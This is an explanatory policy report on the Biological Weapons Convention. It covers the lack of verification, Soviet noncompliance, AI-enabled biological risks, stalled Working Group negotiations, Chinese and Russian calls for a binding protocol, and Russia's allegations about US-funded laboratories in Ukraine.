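# China, Russia and the Biological Weapons Convention: Verification, Laboratory Allegations and AI

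## What the Convention bans and why compliance is not checked

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in March 1975, and 189 states are now party to it. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). None of its 15 articles creates an inspectorate or requires a state to open a laboratory to outsiders. In a December 2026 video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and a way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

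China and Russia both say they want to close the last of these gaps with a legally binding verification system, which would use measures such as declarations, visits and investigations to check whether states keep their obligations. Russia, like the United Kingdom and the United States, is one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official texts.

### The obligations

Eight of the articles matter for the disputes that China and Russia are involved in.

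- Under Article I, each state party undertakes never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons.
- Article II obliges states to destroy any such weapons they hold, or to turn the material to peaceful use.
- Article III forbids them to transfer the weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them.
- Article IV requires each state to take whatever national measures it needs to prevent the same activities on its own territory.
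- Article V commits states to consult one another when a problem arises in applying the treaty. A formal meeting for this purpose is an Article V consultation.
- Article VI lets a state ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach. Each of the Council's five permanent members, China and Russia included, can veto the investigation. Russia tried both the Article V and the Article VI route in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine.
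- Article VII promises help to a state party that a violation has put in danger.
- Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Importing countries cite it when another state refuses them an export licence.

Article I does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited. States parties have since agreed that Article I rules out use as well. The UN can investigate alleged use through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is separate from the Convention and does not cover stockpiles that have not been used.

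Article I bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) words it in its summary of the treaty, rather than listing forbidden germs. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax bacteria to test whether a new vaccine protects animals, but if it grows the same strain in the same equipment to fill a weapon, it breaks the treaty from the first day, even though no weapon exists yet. Quantity also counts as evidence, since a vaccine trial needs only a modest amount and a laboratory with vastly more would struggle to explain it.

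The criterion applies automatically to organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, whereas a list of banned agents would have gone out of date within a few years. But it also makes lawfulness depend on purpose, which a visitor to a laboratory cannot see.

### Why biology is hard to verify

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium that enter a nuclear plant with what leaves it, and if a few kilograms are missing, the operator has to explain why. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can make a less exact comparison between the raw materials a factory bought and the products it shipped.

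That sum doesn't work for living things, because organisms multiply and there is no fixed total to check against. A small sample can become a large stock, so an inspector would learn very little from the amount in a freezer today about how much the facility held last month or could hold next month. A state could also destroy its stock before a visit and lose little if it kept a sample.

Compliance is also hard to check because making biological weapons takes the same equipment as an ordinary vaccine plant. Most dangerous pathogens occur in nature, so finding one in a laboratory proves little. Checking compliance would therefore mean judging whether a site's activity as a whole (its staff, safety precautions and output) fits the purpose its owners declare, and governments that distrust each other will judge differently. Companies also worry that inspectors will steal trade secrets.

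None of this makes verification impossible, but experts disagree about how much confidence a good system could give. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, examines what a modern weapons programme might look like and which tools could help detect one. China helped fund the research. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, before the talks failed in 2001.

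In the meantime, states have confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks, biodefence work and related matters. States parties agreed on them in 1986 and revised them in 1991 and 2011. Nobody checks the reports, and a state that files nothing faces no penalty. The Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's very small secretariat, collects them but has no authority to question their contents. Many states struggle even to fill in the forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed offering these states training courses and letting them file partial reports as an interim step. It also acknowledged that voluntary transparency is no substitute for verification. Governments with nothing to hide can use the measures to reassure their neighbours, but nothing stops others from leaving out what they want to conceal.

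### What the Soviet Union got away with

The Soviet Union was a depositary of the Convention and a party from the day it entered into force, but it still expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical company but did much of its work for the military. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

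In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They repeated this explanation when the United States raised the matter in 1980. The United States had no effective way to pursue it further, because a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. The truth came out in other ways. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

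This history does not quite prove that the Convention needs inspectors, though people often cite it as proof. American and British teams visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, under an arrangement outside the Convention. They came away suspicious, and their hosts went on denying everything. Routine visits in the 1970s might have ended the same way. But with no checks at all, the Soviet government could run a very large illegal programme for some 17 years with almost no diplomatic consequences, and other states could not turn their suspicions into a finding.

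### What AI adds

AI-bio convergence is the use of AI to make biological designs and predictions or to help carry out biological work, whether for beneficial or harmful purposes. AI can predict a protein's shape from its genetic sequence and propose proteins that do not exist in nature. General-purpose chatbots can explain the published literature and answer questions about laboratory work. AI design now extends to whole viruses. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the states parties' current negotiations, opened their August 2026 session by pointing to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. He said this brought new security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) by Richard Guthrie, a long-standing observer of the meetings.

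States worry that AI might let people with less training do what once took a team of specialists. Guterres said in December that the new tools were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. States also worry that someone might use AI to design an agent that existing methods would not detect and existing medicines would not treat. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI-enabled risks alongside threats to agriculture and materiel, and argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats.

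Guterres and Meyer were both addressing a negotiation they wanted to speed up, and neither quantified the danger. It is fairly clear that the ban itself needs no amendment, because the general purpose criterion already covers an AI-designed virus made as a weapon. The problem is checking compliance. If a hostile programme needs fewer specialists and does more of its early work on computers, other governments have less to detect, and they had difficulty detecting the Soviet programme.

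### The Working Group and the rule of consensus

The negotiations that Meyer chairs date from the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. Review conferences take place roughly every five years, and this one set up a Working Group, open to all states parties, to recommend ways to strengthen the Convention. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists seven topics for the group: international cooperation under Article X, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance under Article VII, and organisation and finance. The mandate allows for legally binding measures.

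Under the same document, the group is to make recommendations on two new mechanisms. One would review scientific developments, including AI, and advise states parties. The other would support international cooperation, which matters most to developing countries. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms mirrored each other, which Guthrie took as a sign of how closely the two are linked politically.

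The group works by consensus, without voting. The chair asks whether a text is acceptable, and it is adopted if no state party objects. A single objection can block a paragraph or, at the end, the whole report. The 2022 conference reached consensus by dropping or postponing most of what was contentious, which Guthrie called "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). In December 2024, a single state party undid much of that year's progress on the final evening of the session, according to an article reposted on Longterm Wiki.

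Countries can block agreement over a single word. On the last afternoon of the August 2026 session, delegates discussed whether to say that a new advisory group "should" report on international cooperation. The United States preferred "may", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting. Iran refused and asked for firmer wording, France suggested keeping all the options open, and the chair moved on without agreement.

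There is a reasonable case for the rule, because measures on biological weapons that Russia, China or the United States had voted against would probably not change what those countries do, and their conduct is what other states most need to influence. But the rule also favors states that are content with things as they are, because they can get their way by doing nothing. Guthrie wrote that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States also objected to letting donors other than states parties pay into a cooperation fund, and it was the only delegation to stay outside an agreement on geographical and gender language for choosing scientific experts.

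The draft report uses colours to show what delegations have agreed. Green marks text agreed in formal session, and yellow marks text agreed only in informal talks. Unhighlighted text is still open, with disputed proposals in square brackets. By the end of August, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow.

That number makes the draft look somewhat closer to agreement than it is, because it measures words and the hardest questions take up few of them. Those questions are how far the new bodies should work by consensus, what powers the annual Meeting of States Parties should have, and how to treat economic sanctions and export restrictions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, singles out controls on transfers as deeply contested. Yellow text can also meet objections, as it did on the first day of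 the August session, when delegations balked at the first yellow paragraph the chair tried to turn green. Even green text is provisional, because a state may withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

The Review Conference had hoped for a finished report by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the seventh session closed that December without one, and two more sessions in 2026 did not produce one either. The tenth session, the last under the current mandate, runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December and must set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review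 Conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

When the tenth session opened on 7 December, delegations had still not adopted the report, and Guterres urged them to reach consensus within the week. The draft provides for another working group to continue discussing verification, but not for inspectors. In August, delegations were still arguing over whether any arrangements the group considered could be legally binding.

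## The demand for a legally binding verification protocol

States parties were much closer to having inspectors in 2001 than they are today. After six years of talks, their chairman presented a complete draft protocol, and the United States rejected it. Russia blames the United States by name, and China does so indirectly. They are largely right about who ended the talks. But China had asked in spring 2001 to return to an older, unfinished text, and Russia had spent much of the negotiation on an idea that many delegations thought would weaken the ban.

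### From 21 measures to a draft treaty

The Convention's drafters did not expect international inspections. In 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley told negotiators in Geneva that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological weapons, because a state could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in "a small house or large garage". Feakes, who heads the Convention's Implementation Support Unit, quotes the speech in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023).

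Iraq's biological weapons programme, which drew wide attention after the 1991 Gulf War, changed some minds about verification. That year the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group reported on 21 possible measures in September 1993. Governments could carry out some of these from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, sharing data on exports and watching sites by satellite. Others required visits to a site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or give workers medical examinations.

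The experts concluded that the measures could, to varying degrees, increase confidence that states were keeping their obligations. They also warned of technical shortcomings (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). This modest finding is evidence against the claim that verification is pointless, but it doesn't show that any particular system would catch a state determined to cheat.

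In 1994 states parties created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding agreement. Its mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance and the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked every disputed passage. Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones in the last version. In April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a "composite text" containing his own guesses at where states might compromise. He hoped the group would finish by November.

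Tóth's draft would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological and Toxin Weapons to run a system of declarations, visits and investigations. Each state would have declared its most relevant activities every year, in six categories that included biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories. The organisation's staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations' accuracy, and could have asked a state to clarify any declaration that looked wrong. Only an investigation would have implied an accusation, because it would have begun when one state suspected another of a breach. Investigators would have gone to the suspect facility or to the place where people had fallen ill.

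On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft because it would be ineffective. Revill and colleagues add that Washington also wanted to protect secret biodefence work, and that American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. The draft could be both ineffective and too intrusive, because a visitor might see enough of a vaccine plant to worry its owner and still learn nothing about a secret programme in an undeclared building.

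Supporters of routine visits usually reply that they would push a cheating state out of its ordinary laboratories and into hidden ones, which cost more and which a defector or satellite might expose. This matters because the Soviet programme, through Biopreparat, relied heavily on sites that passed for civilian ones. That September, The New York Times reported that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research, which made the American concern about biodefence secrets look less innocent.

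Because the group worked by consensus, one country's refusal was enough to stop the negotiations. Guthrie recalled for CBW Events in December 2025 that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States and could have done so if the group had been able to vote.

### What China and Russia wanted in the talks

On 4 May 2001, China joined Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka in a statement urging the group to resume negotiations "based on the rolling text". There was a fair argument for this, because the compromises in the composite text were Tóth's and governments had not negotiated them. But returning to the rolling text would have reopened more than a thousand disputes with about six months to go. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, says that China took an active part in the talks and regretted their failure, but does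 not mention the joint statement.

Russia pressed for precise definitions and for lists of agents with threshold quantities. Lists make inspections easier because inspectors know which organisms to look for. Western delegations worried that a threshold would look like permission to hold anything below it, which would undercut the general purpose criterion. At the Ninth Review Conference, a working paper that the United Nations (2022) circulated in English and Russian still called for a protocol with lists of pathogens, toxins and specialised equipment. Lists are fairly harmless as a guide to what states should declare, but as a definition of what the treaty bans, they would go out of date even faster now than in 2001.

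In 1992 Russia also agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, and teams from each side toured civilian sites over the next two years. The arrangement broke down over military sites, and Russia never opened its military biological institutes to the Western teams.

Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared Washington's concerns about the protocol to some extent, and that by 2001 most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" in the talks. Because the United States rejected the text, none of these governments had to decide whether they could accept it.

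### The case Russia and China make now

Russian diplomats have used much the same wording for years. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia wants a "universal, legally binding and non-discriminatory protocol" covering all the Convention's articles, with an effective verification mechanism. "Non-discriminatory" means the same rules would apply to everyone. Because the protocol would also cover Article X, a body checking for weapons might also examine whether one country had unfairly denied another an export licence. In a statement carried by Embassy Life, Russia accuses the United States of having "unjustifiably blocked" such an agreement since 2001.

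The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) rejects the claim that the Convention cannot be verified, saying that VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group found otherwise, and points to specific proposals in a Russian working paper. According to UNODA's list of documents, Russia submitted two papers on verification in December 2023. One covered the concept and methods of a possible verification mechanism, and the other covered the lessons of VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group.

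China's support is also long-standing. NTI's *China Biological Overview* notes that China's defence white paper of 2000 called for a verification mechanism. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) called such a mechanism "the most effective means for ensuring compliance" and building trust. He asked the Working Group to prepare for a return to multilateral negotiations. According to its Foreign Ministry, China made the same request in a December 2023 paper on verification "under new circumstances".

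A year before Shen spoke, Sun (2024), in *Remarks by Mr. SUN Xiaobo, Director General of Arms Control Department*, said that China "firmly supports" a binding protocol and, in the long term, also favours an international organisation dedicated to biological arms control and biosecurity. In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University describe some of the verification tools. Microbial forensics could use genetic sequences to trace a sample to its origin, and AI could search large datasets for signs of irregular research.

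In these speeches Vorontsov, Shen and Sun did not say who would choose the sites for visits or whether their governments would open military laboratories, though a protocol's success would depend on both. Their remarks about the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the chemical treaty and was the model for Tóth's organisation, are a better clue to their position. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, over Russian and Chinese opposition, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Vorontsov called that power "illegitimate" and accused Western countries of turning the OPCW into a political tool. Shen said more mildly that states should avoid attribution efforts that go beyond the treaty's mandate.

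This argument is more than an excuse, because an inspectorate is of little use once many of its members stop trusting it. But Vorontsov also said that only consensus decisions could guarantee reliable implementation of the Convention. If that rule applied to an inspectorate's findings, a state that inspectors caught breaking the Convention could block the finding against it.

### The case for smaller steps

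Revill and colleagues think the protocol has become "virtually an article of faith" for some governments. They doubt that the great powers could agree on one now, and they propose more limited work. States parties could hold a second VEREX to look at newer tools, such as microbial forensics and open-source data. They could also write clear procedures for Article V consultations and Article VI complaints, so that a government that suspects a violation knows what happens next. They would also need to enlarge the secretariat, which had three people when the study came out.

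This is attractive because states could start on most of it without a new treaty. In August 2025 some delegations suggested practice visits, in which countries would try out inspection methods at one another's facilities. These visits would cost little and replace a good deal of speculation with experience.

Supporters of a protocol answer that no effective verification system is voluntary. A state with something to hide will decline a visit, and the record of the confidence-building measures suggests that even many compliant states will neglect the paperwork. Some supporters also worry that small steps will become a substitute for a binding protocol. They seem right that the core of any system must be compulsory, but this is a weak argument against practice visits, which a future protocol would need anyway.

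The two camps' positions are closer than they sound. According to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023), no delegation argued in December 2023 that the Convention needed no binding measures. Delegations disagreed about whether all measures had to be binding or only a core set. Only one tool, the routine inspection of industrial sites, drew a specific objection, from a single delegation.

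By August 2025 there was broad support for an open-ended working group, which any state party can join, on compliance and verification. Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) that the group might meet for 20 days a year. The secretariat put the cost at roughly $600,000 a year, about 30 per cent of the Convention's current budget. Delegations mostly agreed that verification should start with national declarations, which an international body would evaluate, but there was much less agreement on what should happen if a declaration looked wrong.

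### Trump's offer

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because American governments had opposed a verification system for more than two decades.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant" two days later, as quoted in VOI's *Kremlin Praises President Trump's Initiative To Stop Biological Weapons Development*. He added that it would be better to document it internationally. China was more reserved. Shen spoke in the disarmament committee a month after Trump and welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides", but did not mention Trump's proposal. Vorontsov did not mention it there either.

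In his UN speech, Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), on the arms control blog The Trench, found "little substance" in what he said. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged states parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, attended a US side event in Geneva in December 2025. Guthrie took his presence as a sign of high-level attention and noted that many aspects of the plan remained unresolved.

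AI could plausibly help with the off-site measures on the 1993 list. It could read thousands of declarations and papers, compare them with trade data and satellite images, and flag a laboratory whose purchases don't fit its stated work. Inspectors would then have to visit the laboratory, and AI would not give them the right to enter it. States would also have to agree on who builds the system and what data it uses. In August 2025, some delegations were already uneasy about any use of open sources.

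American delegates then took positions in the Working Group that are hard to reconcile with the speech. The draft report said the new verification group might consider "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase from the Working Group's mandate. In February 2026 that phrase revived the argument over whether any non-binding measure could count as verification. Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the United States also proposed limiting the group to Articles I and II. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

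The narrower scope has some merit. Articles I and II contain the ban on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them, and inspectors who also had to police technology sharing might spend much of their time on trade disputes. But the American wording would have left out Article III, which forbids states to help anyone else make the weapons. CBW Events reported that on the last day of the August session, the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise that borrowed the language of Article I, and delegations provisionally accepted almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs on what the group might discuss. They had not settled whether the outcome would be legally binding.

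### Russia and the one-day meeting

Russia's conduct is no more consistent with its stated aims. The annual Meeting of States Parties was scheduled to last three days in December 2025 but ended on the first day. Delegations adopted the agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Without the rules, they could not hold a substantive discussion.

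Russia had raised the same objection in 2023 and 2024. Its stated concern is how observers, such as the European Union and non-governmental organisations, take part in meetings, and it holds that they should not criticise the positions of states parties. It also interprets the rules as requiring a consensus decision before the EU can submit its views as an official document. CBW Events (2024) reported that Russian delegates complained in a 2024 session that the EU's last such papers had been critical of Russia.

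In December 2025 the chair suspended the meeting for consultations that were supposed to last 20 minutes but took 90. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) that about a dozen delegations spoke afterwards and none explicitly supported Russia. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, warned that the lack of debate could reduce confidence in the Convention. States parties have not held a substantive annual meeting since the 2022 Review Conference.

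SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes Russia's behaviour in these forums as a "campaign to undermine the international architecture against biological weapons". The procedural dispute alone doesn't prove there is such a campaign. It did not stop the verification talks, which are held in the Working Group, and the group met again two months later. But a government willing to give up three annual meetings over criticism from observers would probably find an inspector's report very hard to accept.

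A more cynical reading is that Russia and China can demand a protocol without risk as long as the United States refuses one. The demand makes them look more committed to disarmament than the United States, without their having to say which of their laboratories they would open. This reading is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A detailed American proposal for binding visits would have been a good test, but Trump's speech did not lead to one.

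The cynical reading fits China less well than Russia. In CBW Events (2025), Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the countries that had blocked consensus in recent years. China says it has filed its confidence-building reports every year since 1989. American officials have accused China of keeping elements of an offensive programme, an accusation that contradicts those reports. Neither side can prove its case without visits, so China would have much to gain from a protocol if its account is true.

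### Would a protocol reach AI-enabled misuse?

Suppose a government institute with a high-containment laboratory uses AI to design proteins for vaccines, and a few of its staff have secret orders to look for a weapon. Under a protocol like Tóth's, the government would have to declare the laboratory and describe its work in general terms. If inspectors visited, they could interview scientists and judge whether the staff, equipment and safety precautions suited a vaccine institute. They would have a fair chance of noticing if the institute had far more production capacity than its vaccines needed.

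Inspectors would learn much less about the AI work. The same software can produce useful and harmful designs, the files might sit on a server in another city, and the institute could refuse to show them on ordinary grounds of commercial secrecy. To turn a design into a weapon, somebody still has to make the organism and test it, which takes people and laboratory space that inspectors can see. If better AI reduces the testing needed, visits will reveal less.

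A small private group using a commercial AI model and common equipment in a rented laboratory would have no biodefence contract or high-containment rooms, so its government would have no reason to declare the laboratory. Inspectors choosing from a list of declared sites would never pick it. An investigation could begin only once somebody became suspicious, perhaps because people were already ill. Mulley was referring to governments when he mentioned the large garage, but his point applies better to this kind of group.

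A protocol could help indirectly by requiring governments to declare how they meet their existing obligation under Article IV to prevent biological weapons work on their territory, including any rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Other states could then see which governments had no such rules. Dealing with the group itself would still fall to the police, the DNA suppliers and the company that runs the AI model.

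Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". His objection is reasonable for private groups, at least about inspections. It is less persuasive for state programmes, which need buildings and staff, and which a government can agree to open to inspectors. There is a similar distinction in Chinese thinking. In the UNODA volume, Li and Li want binding verification for states but recommend "soft governance" for terrorists and other non-state actors, meaning responsible research and voluntary codes of conduct for scientists.

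## Russia's allegations about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022 Russia became the first country to take a complaint under the Convention to the Security Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia's documents show that the Pentagon paid for work on dangerous pathogens there, which was already public knowledge, but not that anyone was making a weapon. No independent investigator inspected the laboratories, however, and neither of the procedures Russia used was likely to produce a finding that both sides would accept.

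### What the United States paid for

When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons sites and scientists ended up in 15 countries. In 1991 the United States started a threat reduction programme to secure the sites and ensure that scientists who had lost their incomes did not sell their knowledge. Russia took part in this effort for years. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) reports that in 1994 Russia joined the United States, the European Union and Japan to found a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and that it announced its withdrawal only in 2010. Zanders is an independent researcher who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations.

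The US work in Ukraine was based on a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and the Ukrainian Ministry of Health, which aimed to keep pathogens and expertise away from anyone who might want to make a biological weapon. US funding paid for laboratory safety, equipment and disease surveillance. In 2022 the Pentagon said it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites.

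Russia had made similar accusations about a US-funded laboratory near Tbilisi, Georgia. Georgia opened the laboratory to a peer-review visit, and in 2018 Georgia and Germany reported on the visit to states parties, but the accusations continued.

### Russia's evidence and the answers to it

The Russian Foreign Ministry set out much of Russia's case in *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022). It objected that the 2005 agreement concentrates dangerous strains in a few laboratories with Pentagon support and lets the United States ask for samples. It argued that the agreement would open the way to a breach of Article I if the Americans chose strains for their virulence or resistance to antibiotics, but the paper describes no such request. Russia also said that the pathogen collections had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine.

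The United States answered that much of its help to Ukraine was the peaceful cooperation that states promised under Article X. Keeping strains in fewer, better-guarded buildings is also an ordinary precaution against theft. Russia's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the agreement allowed the Pentagon to restrict access to results. But Zanders found that many of the documents Russia presented as classified had been freely available for years on the websites of the US embassy and of a science centre in Kyiv. Scientists on the projects had also published their findings.

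The Foreign Ministry's paper names several projects run by an American contractor, Black & Veatch. UP-1 studied tick-borne encephalitis virus and rickettsiae, a group of bacteria, in arthropods in north-western Ukraine. UP-2 set up remote monitoring of tularemia and anthrax cases, and UP-8 studied the spread of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus and hantaviruses. The paper calls the company's work research on "potential biological weapons agents". Some of these organisms could serve as weapons, but they also make people ill, so a health ministry would want to know where they are. Under the general purpose criterion, Russia needed evidence of a hostile purpose, which a list of pathogens doesn't provide.

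Two other documents in the paper are more awkward for Washington. A 2018 plan provided American funding for 30 facilities belonging to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence, although the 2005 agreement was with the Ministry of Health. And in 2015 the Kherson office of Ukraine's security service warned in a memo that the projects gave a foreign military a way into Ukrainian laboratories. These are fair reasons to ask questions, but the Kherson memo, as Russia quotes it, doesn't report any weapons work. The office also worried that somebody might use the data to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons.

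On 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion, Russia said its forces had found signs that Ukrainian laboratories had carried out an emergency clean-up to hide a military programme. Two days later Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee she was worried that Russian troops might seize research facilities and their contents. Russia took her remarks as further evidence of secret work. According to Zanders, Ukrainian scientists were following World Health Organization advice to destroy samples that shelling or untrained soldiers might release. Laboratories hiding a military programme would also have destroyed their samples, so the clean-up is weak evidence either way.

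Russia's evidence on delivery devices was weaker. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* lists a US patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare, and a Turkish Bayraktar drone with a system that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. The United States and Ukraine rejected both claims. A patent doesn't show that a government built the invention it describes. Sprayers are also used in farming, so Russia needed to connect this one to a biological agent or a military plan.

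UN disarmament officials told the Security Council in March, May and October 2022 that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical means to investigate. Russia replied that the UN was relying on Ukraine's own confidence-building reports, which nobody had checked. That is true, and it makes the UN statements weaker evidence against the allegations than people often suggest. Lentzos cites a group of independent specialists who went further than the UN, concluding in March 2022 that Russia was exploiting the complexity of biological research to spread disinformation.

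### What American officials have said since 2025

When Vorontsov called for a protocol in October 2025, he also said that information from the US administration about USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had confirmed Russia's claims. He said the agency had helped finance "the development of the biological weapon", but he did not name an official or a document. He may have been referring to Elon Musk, then a White House adviser, who wrote on social media in February 2025 that USAID had funded bioweapon research, "including COVID-19". Musk's post included no evidence and did not mention Ukraine.

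A June 2026 release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is more substantial. In *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), Director Tulsi Gabbard announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The release also cited an earlier intelligence warning that one US-funded laboratory in Ukraine probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack. Gabbard said the records vindicated concerns that others had dismissed as misinformation (Macias, 2026, *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation*). A story from the Russian state outlet RT, reposted by Russia Herald as *US publishes docs on dangerous Ukrainian biolabs*, said the documents confirmed that the laboratories had worked with "potential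 bioweapons".

The release from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) doesn't supply the missing evidence of a weapon. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, gives ODNI's figure for Ukraine as 40 laboratories, fewer than the Pentagon had acknowledged four years earlier. It adds that ODNI accused the laboratories of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Such work can be reckless without being part of a weapons programme. Even so, the release makes it harder for Washington to dismiss questions about the laboratories, since its own intelligence chief is now asking some of them.

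### The consultation of August and September 2022

Russia took its claims to the Security Council three times between March and May 2022. According to the Council's record, a UN official at the May meeting encouraged any state with concerns about compliance to use the Convention's own procedures. Russia did so a month later.

On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note with documents attached and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States answered on the tenth day that the documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V.

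States parties had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, to consider Cuba's allegation that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest. That meeting ended without a conclusion. The second, chaired by Hungary, opened on 26 August 2022 with a short procedural session and resumed from 5 to 9 September. The sessions were private, but states could publish their papers, and more than 70 are available. Delegations from 89 states parties attended, fewer than half the membership, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

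Lentzos read the statements and sorted the participants by position:

- Russia alone said that the United States and Ukraine had violated the Convention.
- Eight states supported Russia's use of the procedure, and most of them said that questions remained: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.
- Forty-two states rejected the allegations, in addition to the United States and Ukraine.
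- Twelve supported the Convention and its procedures without taking a side on the allegations.
- Twenty-five took no public position.

News reports often gave the score as 35 to 7, which makes it sound as though seven governments had endorsed the charge. None did.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *FCM final report* (2022) welcomed the three countries' efforts to clarify their positions and recorded that "no consensus was reached regarding the outcome". Any other result was very unlikely, because a conclusion required the agreement of everyone present, including Russia and the two countries it accused. Jozef Goldblat, an expert in international law, had pointed out in 1972 that direct consultation is useless between countries at war.

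### The complaint and the vote

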